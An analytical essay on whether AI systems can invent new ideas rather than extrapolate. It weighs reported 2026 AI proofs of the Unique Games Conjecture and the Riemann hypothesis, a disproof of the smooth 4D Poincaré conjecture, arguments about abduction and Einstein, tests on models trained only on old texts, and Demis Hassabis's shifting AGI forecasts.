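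AlphaEvolve's results on wider sets of problems are more mixed. At its launch, Google DeepMind said the system had matched the best known result in about 75% of more than 50 open problems in mathematics and beaten it in about 20%. In the 2025 study that Terence Tao co-wrote, which covered 67 problems, the system again matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. Only the improvements count as extrapolation. These rates depend on the choice of problems, and the method suits problems where a program can score each attempt.

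Writing a good evaluator can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. They often learned what to ask for only after seeing early results. Budd and Scarfe argue more generally that much recent progress in AI comes from constraints that people add from outside, and AlphaEvolve fits that description well. The experts still decided what would be worth finding, which is the part of the process closest to invention.

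### The AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist works on questions whose answers no program can score. Several AI agents propose hypotheses, then criticise and rank one another's. The system's best-known test, in early 2025, came from José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London, who study how genes, including antibiotic resistance genes, spread between bacteria.

The researchers asked the co-scientist why certain mobile pieces of DNA turn up in so many bacterial species. These pieces can build the shell of a virus-like particle but not the tail, and the tail determines which bacteria the particle can enter. In about two days, the system produced its top hypothesis, that the pieces use tails from a range of viruses. Penadés's team had already reached the same conclusion after years of work and confirmed it in experiments, but had not yet published it.

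The unpublished experiments made this a good check on whether the hypothesis was correct, but they don't settle how much of it was new. New Scientist pointed out in March 2025 that the co-scientist had been given the team's 2023 paper, which showed that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. At the time, the researchers thought the pieces could use only tails from viruses infecting the same cell, so the remaining step was to drop that restriction. Penadés replied that everything had been published, but in separate places, and that the system had put it together.

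Hassabis wrote in 2026 that the system had "independently arrived at" the hypothesis. That is fair for the final step, but it omits that much of the answer had already been published. Penadés described the co-scientist as combining known findings, which puts the result closer to interpolation than to Move 37. The researchers supplied the question, so the result is not invention.

The co-scientist also offered four other hypotheses. Penadés told the BBC that all four made sense and that his team was now working on one it had never thought of. If experiments confirm that one, it will be stronger evidence of extrapolation than the hypothesis that made the news.

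## The open problems that AI solved in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions or partial progress on 372 open mathematics problems, all produced by one unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's October 2026 post *New Math from OpenAI*. The model therefore solved or made partial progress on about 9% of them.

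Some of the answers surprised the people who had asked the questions. In 2007 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation on its qubits efficiently if it could consult the right table of yes-or-no answers. The model proved that it could. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that most specialists had expected the opposite.

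A result like this is at least extrapolation on Hassabis's scale, because experts had not found it and most believed the opposite. It is harder to say whether any of the solutions is also invention, since people had posed the questions. That depends on what was new in each proof, which varies a lot between problems.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It is about puzzles in which every rule links two unknowns, and the value of either one determines the other. For example, every guest at a party might have to wear one of ten colours, with a rule that Bob's colour comes straight after Ann's on a circular list. If the guests can obey all the rules at once, it is easy to work out how by picking a colour for Ann, following the rules from guest to guest, and trying another colour for Ann if two rules clash.

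This method fails when even the best arrangement violates a few rules. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish a party where the guests could obey 99% of the rules from one where they could obey at most 1%. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The conjecture also covers any other pair of percentages, however close to 100 and 0.

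Computer scientists cared about the conjecture mainly for what it implies. The Max Cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

Specialists had worked on the question for two decades. One was the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Rumours of an AI proof began to spread in September 2026. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists then rushed to publish a milestone result of their own. OpenAI released the full proof in October, with a version in Lean.

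The most original part of the proof seems to be a code. In this field, a code is a way of writing a short message as a much longer string, so that a checker can test the string by reading only a few characters. The standard "long code" turns a choice among ten colours into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 bits, one for every set of colours. A bit is 1 if the set contains the chosen colour and 0 otherwise. A noise test compares the bits for two nearly identical sets, which almost always agree if the string encodes a single colour. Strings that do not encode a single colour tend to fail the test.

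On the evening of the release, Moshkovitz texted Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The code was different from both the long code and the more compact short code, and she compared it to the work of aliens. She thought there might be a proof using a more natural code. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI model to help her read it.

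These were first impressions, and Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently no human had understood the proof yet. But Moshkovitz knew the existing codes well, so her opinion that this one is new carries weight. People gave the model its goal, but the conjecture does not mention codes, so the model had to come up with this one.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number x above 1 is prime with probability 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. This predicts about 78,627 primes up to a million. The true count is 78,498, a difference of 129. Under the hypothesis, the difference never grows much faster than the square root of the range, which for a million is 1,000. Riemann's own version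 is that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the primes, lie on a single line in the complex plane.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independently written proof checkers accepted it.

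This result answers a possible doubt about the October release, that the model had solved whichever famous problems happened to suit it. In a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as a milestone for AI for decades. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035.

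But Alpöge steered the work, and his letter announcing the proof gives some idea of how much. The proof builds on an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a simpler analogue of the Riemann hypothesis by showing that a certain set of points had to be small. Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero several times over at every point in the set, in the sense that (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero m times at each point, the set can contain at most D/m points. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 that is zero 10 times at each point would limit the set to 100 points.

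Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. Mathematicians detect a polynomial's repeated zeros by differentiating it, but they cannot differentiate a whole number in the ordinary sense. Alpöge writes that he was already combining two ideas in a simplified "toy" setting, and that he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. This led them to theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift mimics one repeated zero. Claude then suggested chaining together √X lifts to study the primes up to X, or 1,000 lifts for X = 1,000,000. Alpöge says this was one of tens of contributions that left him in awe.

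On this account, Alpöge supplied the analogy and the setting, and Claude supplied decisive steps. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* likewise concluded that the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. If the chain of lifts is an invention, Claude deserves only part of the credit. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore weaker evidence of machine invention than the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, even though the Riemann hypothesis is the more famous problem.

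The evidence about who did what is also thin. It comes mainly from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. Experts could not follow the outline in the letter, and one told Quanta Magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person". Alpöge claimed that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages.

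On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that this version passed the same kinds of checks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has also drafted a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of AI models, but the draft still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove.

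Until someone finishes such an account, mathematicians can say more about which existing mathematics the proof uses than about what is new in it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) writes that, from a very early look, the proof appears to use the full power of the Langlands program, a web of deep connections between number theory and symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

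### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

Topologists count two spaces as the same if they can stretch and bend one into the other without tearing or gluing. A stricter standard also requires the match to be smooth, meaning that it and its inverse have derivatives of every order. An exotic sphere is the same as an ordinary sphere by the first standard but not the second. John Milnor found exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956.

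Michael Freedman proved in 1982 that any four-dimensional space with certain basic features of the sphere can be matched to it continuously. The smooth Poincaré conjecture was that the match can always be made smooth. In papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing exotic four-dimensional spheres. *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026) reports that the six papers total about 465 pages. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the central theorem.

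Mathematicians usually show that a sphere is exotic by calculating an invariant, a quantity or algebraic object that must be the same for any two spaces that match smoothly. If the sphere's invariant differs from the ordinary sphere's, no smooth match exists. Failing to find a match is not enough, because a better mathematician might find one.

The model gave two proofs, each using a different invariant. One uses "lasagna modules", which record how surfaces can sit inside a four-dimensional space. For the ordinary sphere, the module has one dimension, so any two of its elements are multiples of each other. The model built surfaces in the new spaces that give independent elements, so these spaces can't be smoothly equivalent to the ordinary sphere. The other proof counts monopoles, which are solutions to equations from physics. Lean has checked the monopole proof but not the lasagna one.

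*The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) describes the first proof as following a programme that Kim Morrison helped to develop. Morrison had also defined lasagna modules with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. So people had supplied the question, the concept of an exotic sphere, and an invariant with a plan for using it. The spaces are new, and decades of human attempts had produced no accepted example. But people had already specified what properties such a space must have, just as the rules of Go specified what would count as a win before Move 37. This is the clearest case of extrapolation among the three solutions.

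### Whether a new construction is an invention

Answering someone else's question can require new mathematics. Around 1830, Évariste Galois worked on the old problem of which polynomial equations can be solved using only arithmetic and roots. To answer it, he developed the idea of a group, which grew into group theory. Tomaso Poggio named group theory at the 2023 panel as an example of what AI might have to invent. If Galois was an inventor, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture could also involve invention, even though Khot posed the conjecture.

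In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. Mathematics differs from Go in that a proof can add concepts that mathematicians go on to use elsewhere, whereas a brilliant move leaves the game unchanged.

The new code in the Unique Games proof is the best candidate for such a concept among the three cases. Groups turned out to be useful far beyond equations, but nobody knows yet whether the code is useful beyond this proof. It will be strong evidence of invention if other mathematicians start using the code on their own problems, though the code will look more like an ingenious move if it only ever works once.

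Usefulness to others is not quite enough, though. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians built on the result and substantially improved it within weeks. But its originality lay in using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, which in Margaret Boden's terms is closer to combining familiar ideas than to creating a new one.

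In *The fall of the theorem economy*, published in April before the autumn proofs, the mathematician Bessis (2026) argues that the creative part of mathematics lies in concepts and definitions. His main example is a theorem of his own. Stating it exactly and proving it were straightforward, but it was hard to sense that something like it ought to be true and to find the definitions that made it easy to express. He later used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture. That result did much more for his reputation, but he considers the definitions the better work.

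Bessis's argument supports Hassabis's view that proving a famous theorem is not the highest form of creativity, but it does not justify dismissing the AI proofs. Bessis's definition became a key part of the proof of an existing conjecture, and an AI proof could contain an equally valuable definition that people would discover only by reading the proof.

Other mathematicians worry more about understanding. In *If math is more than proof*, the mathematics educator Sanderson (2026) argues that proofs used to serve as a proxy for understanding, and wants academics to get credit for explaining results well. In September, days before OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the behaviour of fluids, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

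These are good reasons to want readable proofs, but they mostly concern how proofs help people. A machine could invent a concept that no human yet understands, so an unreadable proof is not evidence against invention, although it does stop anyone from confirming that invention occurred.

### The goalpost charge

Less than a week after the Riemann proof, a fellow researcher told the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström that AI is incapable of genuine creativity, and that this is why no AI has come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, replies that people have never moved the goalposts so frantically. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, had complained similarly in September about people who respond to each achievement by demanding the next one.

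The charge may well be fair to Häggström's colleague, but it mostly doesn't apply to Hassabis, who was already asking for new conjectures in October 2023, three years before OpenAI's release. It has some merit when applied to the difficulty of the conjecture he asks for, because by early 2026, as AI was beginning to solve Erdős problems, he had raised the standard from a non-trivial conjecture to one on a par with Riemann's.

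Häggström's stronger objection is that AI, almost by definition, cannot currently meet the Riemann standard. A mathematical question takes years to acquire the prestige of the Riemann hypothesis, and AI models have been capable of independent mathematical research for less than a year. The history of the hypothesis supports him. Riemann put the search for a proof aside in 1859 because he did not need it for his immediate purpose, and David Hilbert included the problem in his famous list 41 years later.

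This objection applies to a demand for fame, but it is much weaker against the 2023 version, because experts do not need decades to decide whether a conjecture is new and non-trivial. Moshkovitz took one evening to decide that a code was unlike the ones she knew. An AI system could meet that lower standard soon after its conjecture appeared, even if nobody could say for years whether the conjecture matched Riemann's.

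Hassabis's view of the three results is unclear. Torres's digest of early reactions to the Riemann proof includes nothing from him, and no comment by him on the other two has turned up. In January he said that it didn't matter how many Erdős problems AI solved, which suggests that he would call all three extrapolation. But he was talking about the number of problems solved, so he might judge a solution that contains a new construction differently.

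## Tests of invention and Hassabis's revised forecasts

People posed the questions behind all of those proofs, so the proofs are weak evidence on whether AI could find a new starting point for itself. Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that today's language models could not. It was a position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

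### The argument from Einstein's lift

Zahavy uses a classification by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who explained it with a bag of beans. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If all the beans in the bag are white and these beans came from it, then these beans are white. Induction works out the rule from cases. If every bean from the bag so far has been white, they probably all are. Abduction guesses at an explanation. If the beans on the table are white and so are the beans in the bag, perhaps the beans on the table came from the bag. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but can't do the kind of abduction that produces a new theory.

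His case study is general relativity. When Einstein started work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate. Its only known failure was that Mercury's orbit turned about a hundredth of a degree per century more than the theory predicted, and astronomers attributed the difference to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. It might also have added a planet, a much simpler repair than curving space and time.

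Einstein started from a thought experiment instead. In it, a physicist stands in a closed lift accelerating upwards through empty space. If she lets go of a hammer and a feather from the same height, the floor reaches both at once, so they seem to fall at the same rate, as they would under gravity with no air. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Much of what follows is closer to deduction. For example, a beam of light crossing the lift hits the far wall slightly lower down, because the lift speeds up while the light crosses. Gravity must therefore bend light too.

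Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly do the deductive part. It might avoid Einstein's mistake of 1913, when he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but rejected them, wrongly believing that they did not reduce to Newton's law in weak gravity. Correcting the mistake took Einstein two more years. The model would have difficulty before the deductive part, because it has only descriptions of falling, whereas Einstein could imagine the sensation. Zahavy proposes training AI in interactive simulated worlds, where it could cut the lift's cable and observe the result.

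This argument relies on one historical case and isn't independent support for Hassabis. Zahavy writes that Hassabis's remarks on invention led him to investigate the subject, and Zahavy's example of a promising simulator, Genie, is a Google DeepMind system.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim about physical experience. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point to Max Planck's hypothesis of 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in packets of size E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. Planck reached it through mathematics, without imagining any bodily sensation. They also summarise a reply by Zheng-Xin, who notes that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum field theory. Nobody could have done this in 1915, when quantum field theory did not exist, but it means that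 imagining the lift is not the only way to reach the equations.

Balani and Panda still think language models can't make such leaps, because a wrong theory has no consequences for the model. They say Planck had to act because classical physics predicted infinite energy, and that no data pointed towards packets of energy. But Planck started from data. He first found a formula that fitted new measurements, by interpolating between two laws that worked at opposite ends of the spectrum. Two months later, he introduced the packets to explain why the formula worked.

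Some researchers have tested abduction directly. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) reports that models could find a valid explanation in simple made-up worlds but often missed the best one. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) describes problems in which the usual answer breaks one of the stated conditions. Several models dropped the usual answer and found the only correct one. Einstein similarly gave up absolute time, but he had to decide which assumptions to keep without researchers setting the conditions for him.

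*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes Zahavy's limit as still debated, since laboratory tests have confirmed some predictions of Google's AI co-scientist. Those confirmations are evidence that a model can propose correct explanations, but they don't address Zahavy's main point, which is about new axioms.

### Models trained only on old texts

The Einstein test would be more direct, and the independent researcher Michael Hla has tried a version of it. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese summary of a Nature feature, reports that Hla trained a model on text from before 1900. He then gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta. But it did not develop the idea, and it mostly imitated the language of old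 physics books. Hla had even given it the lift thought experiment, the part Zahavy thought a language model could not have supplied.

This failure is weak evidence about what today's best models can do. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested several models trained on old texts with multiple-choice questions from school science. On the harder set, where guessing would score about 25%, Hla's model scored 24%, their own TypewriterLM 28% and the largest, Talkie, 36%. A modern model less than a third of Talkie's size scored 52%. Some questions assume modern knowledge, which is unfair to the models trained on old texts, but a model that scores close to chance on school science was unlikely to discover relativity.

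In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training Talkie on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. They chose that cutoff because American copyright on such works has expired. The cutoff is too late for the Einstein test, since the training text could include accounts of general relativity. They suggest later discoveries as targets, such as the results in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

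So far the researchers have reported a programming test. They showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few short programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. One example encoded a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and a model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All the correct answers were single lines or small edits like this one, and models trained on the modern web did far better. Writing any Python goes beyond the training texts, but the researchers supplied the examples and the task, so this is a small extrapolation at most.

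Later knowledge also leaks into these models. An old book can have a modern introduction, a modern document can have the wrong date, and modern transcription software can insert modern facts. An earlier, smaller version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws, and the current version has picked up some details about the United Nations. Training the model to hold a conversation adds another risk. Levine and colleagues used Claude to rate Talkie's answers, and one version wrote in listicles after this training. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent such effects by limiting their example answers to words from a historical passage and a short list of common words.

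Luo and colleagues checked for leaks partly by measuring how improbable the models rated descriptions of historical events. The models rated events after their cutoffs as more improbable, as expected if no later text had leaked. But this result is an average over many events, so it could miss a single leaked paragraph on curved spacetime, which could be enough to spoil an Einstein test.

A stronger model would need more text, and there may not be enough. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1911 cutoff would leave less. The Einstein test may therefore stay impractical for the models most likely to pass it.

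### Hidden laws and new questions

Researchers can avoid leaks by inventing laws that are absent from models' training data. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research-funding agency ARIA, describes five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth. General-purpose models had up to 24 hours to design experiments and run them with three to six simulated instruments. In their best of three attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal relationship in another world. Neither found more than three of the five rules in physics, ecology or genetics, though scores had risen sharply over the previous six months.

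These results are better evidence than Hla's, because the models were much stronger and could not have memorised the answers. The results still fall short of invention, because ARIA built the instruments and told the models there were laws to find, whereas Einstein had to decide that a theory as accurate as Newton's needed replacing.

Experiments may also matter more than data. According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave a specialised model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model couldn't run experiments. It learned patterns in the orbits but produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system.

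*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) tests whether AI can ask good questions in astronomy. The researchers generated questions as of a past year and checked how later papers dealt with them. With the simplest method, later papers engaged with more than 90% of the questions but answered only about 15%, because most were broad questions about already active topics. Another method started from pairs of published findings in tension with each other. For the most recent cutoff, later papers overturned a premise behind 10% of these questions, compared with none from the simplest method. This suggests that AI can find weak points in a field, although people had told it where to look. The study used GPT-4.1, which is well behind current models.

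In mathematics, computers produced fruitful conjectures long before language models. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote the program Graffiti, which compared numerical properties of networks and proposed inequalities between them. One conjecture was that the average distance between two points in a connected network is never more than the largest number of points you can pick without picking two neighbours. In a chain of four points, for example, the average distance is about 1.7 and you can pick at most two such points. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988.

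Graffiti therefore met the minimum requirement of a new, non-trivial conjecture 35 years before Hassabis said that the language models of 2023 could not. But Fajtlowicz had chosen the properties and the form of the statements, so the program searched a space that a person had defined. This is a good reason to ask for more than novelty, as Hassabis later did.

People also did much of the work in DeepMind's 2021 project on knots. The mathematicians Marc Lackenby and András Juhász suspected a link between two ways of describing a knot. A neural network confirmed the link and indicated which measurements mattered. The mathematicians then turned this into a precise statement and proved it.

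Newer systems may be contributing more of the concepts. According to 张, Mullainathan called an OpenAI model's May 2026 disproof of Erdős's conjecture about unit distances a real conceptual advance because the model introduced some small new abstractions, but added that it was still combining ideas from the existing literature. I think this is closer to invention than Graffiti's work, even though Graffiti posed its own conjectures and the OpenAI model answered someone else's.

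### What Hassabis has changed his mind about

Hassabis's view of current systems has hardly changed. In November 2015 he told the Royal Television Society that machines were far from true creativity. After Move 37 he credited AI with some creativity, but in 2022, in September 2025 and in his AlphaGo anniversary essay of March 2026 he still said it fell short of invention. In a conversation at Stanford, published on 18 June (McDowell, 2026), he said that AlphaGo had produced the novel idea he had been waiting for before using AI for science, but that there were "more levels of creativity" beyond it.

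Between 2023 and 2026, Hassabis made his tests for invention harder in one way, by asking for a much more important conjecture, and easier in another, by choosing a later cutoff for the Einstein test.

Hassabis's forecast for AGI has moved more clearly. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2025, he gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. In April 2026 he said there was a very good chance within five years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). By October he was telling the Wall Street Journal that he expected it in two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

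Outlets disagree about what he said in between. Kanchwala writes that the Journal gave his earlier 2026 forecast as three to five years, but that other outlets cite longer ranges from Davos and from the February summit in India. 澎湃新闻 attributes "three to five years" to the Stanford conversation, but that phrase isn't in the transcript. In the transcript, Hassabis says AGI is only a few years away, "maybe like 20, 30 plus or minus a year", which is evidently an automatic transcription of "2030, plus or minus a year". That is roughly three to five years from June 2026, so the paraphrase is fair.

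Hassabis's expected date came forward by roughly a year between the two interviews, after staying near 2030 since at least July 2025. His forecast of "three to five" years at Stanford centred on 2030, while "two to three" years from October 2026 centres on about April 2029. Some of the difference between the two ranges is due to the time that passed between the interviews.

At Stanford, Hassabis said that AI agents and their use of tools had become useful that year, and that several things he had expected later had already arrived. The two reports of his October remarks quote him saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer" but give no reason in his own words. 澎湃新闻 links the change to Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he also runs, which raised $2.1 billion in May and hoped to apply for its first human trial by the end of the year. Neither report mentions the proofs OpenAI had released two weeks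 earlier.

Hassabis's AGI must be able to invent, so his forecast implies that a system that can come up with something like general relativity or Go should exist by about October 2029. The reasons he has given for the new date don't support this part of the forecast very well. Agents that can use tools are more useful and might run the experiments an inventor needs, but he hasn't said why they would be better at deciding what is worth explaining. Progress on drugs is no better as evidence, because drug design has fairly clear objectives.

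Alphabet benefits when investors and recruits believe that AGI is close, which gives Hassabis some reason to favour a near date. At Stanford he suggested that motives such as raising money might lie behind some of the industry's messaging. But this interest doesn't explain his revision well, because Alphabet had it in 2025 too, when his date was later. That date was also later than a competitor's. Kanchwala notes that in January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected AI to outperform nearly everyone at nearly everything by about 2027 or 2028.

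A high bar for invention could also suit Google by letting it play down the famous proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Hassabis had put invention out of AI's reach by 2022, long before those proofs, and his bar also excludes Google's own AlphaGo and AlphaEvolve. Self-interest more plausibly explains why he raised the bar in 2026, when competitors were starting to solve open problems, but Graffiti shows that the lower bar was too low.
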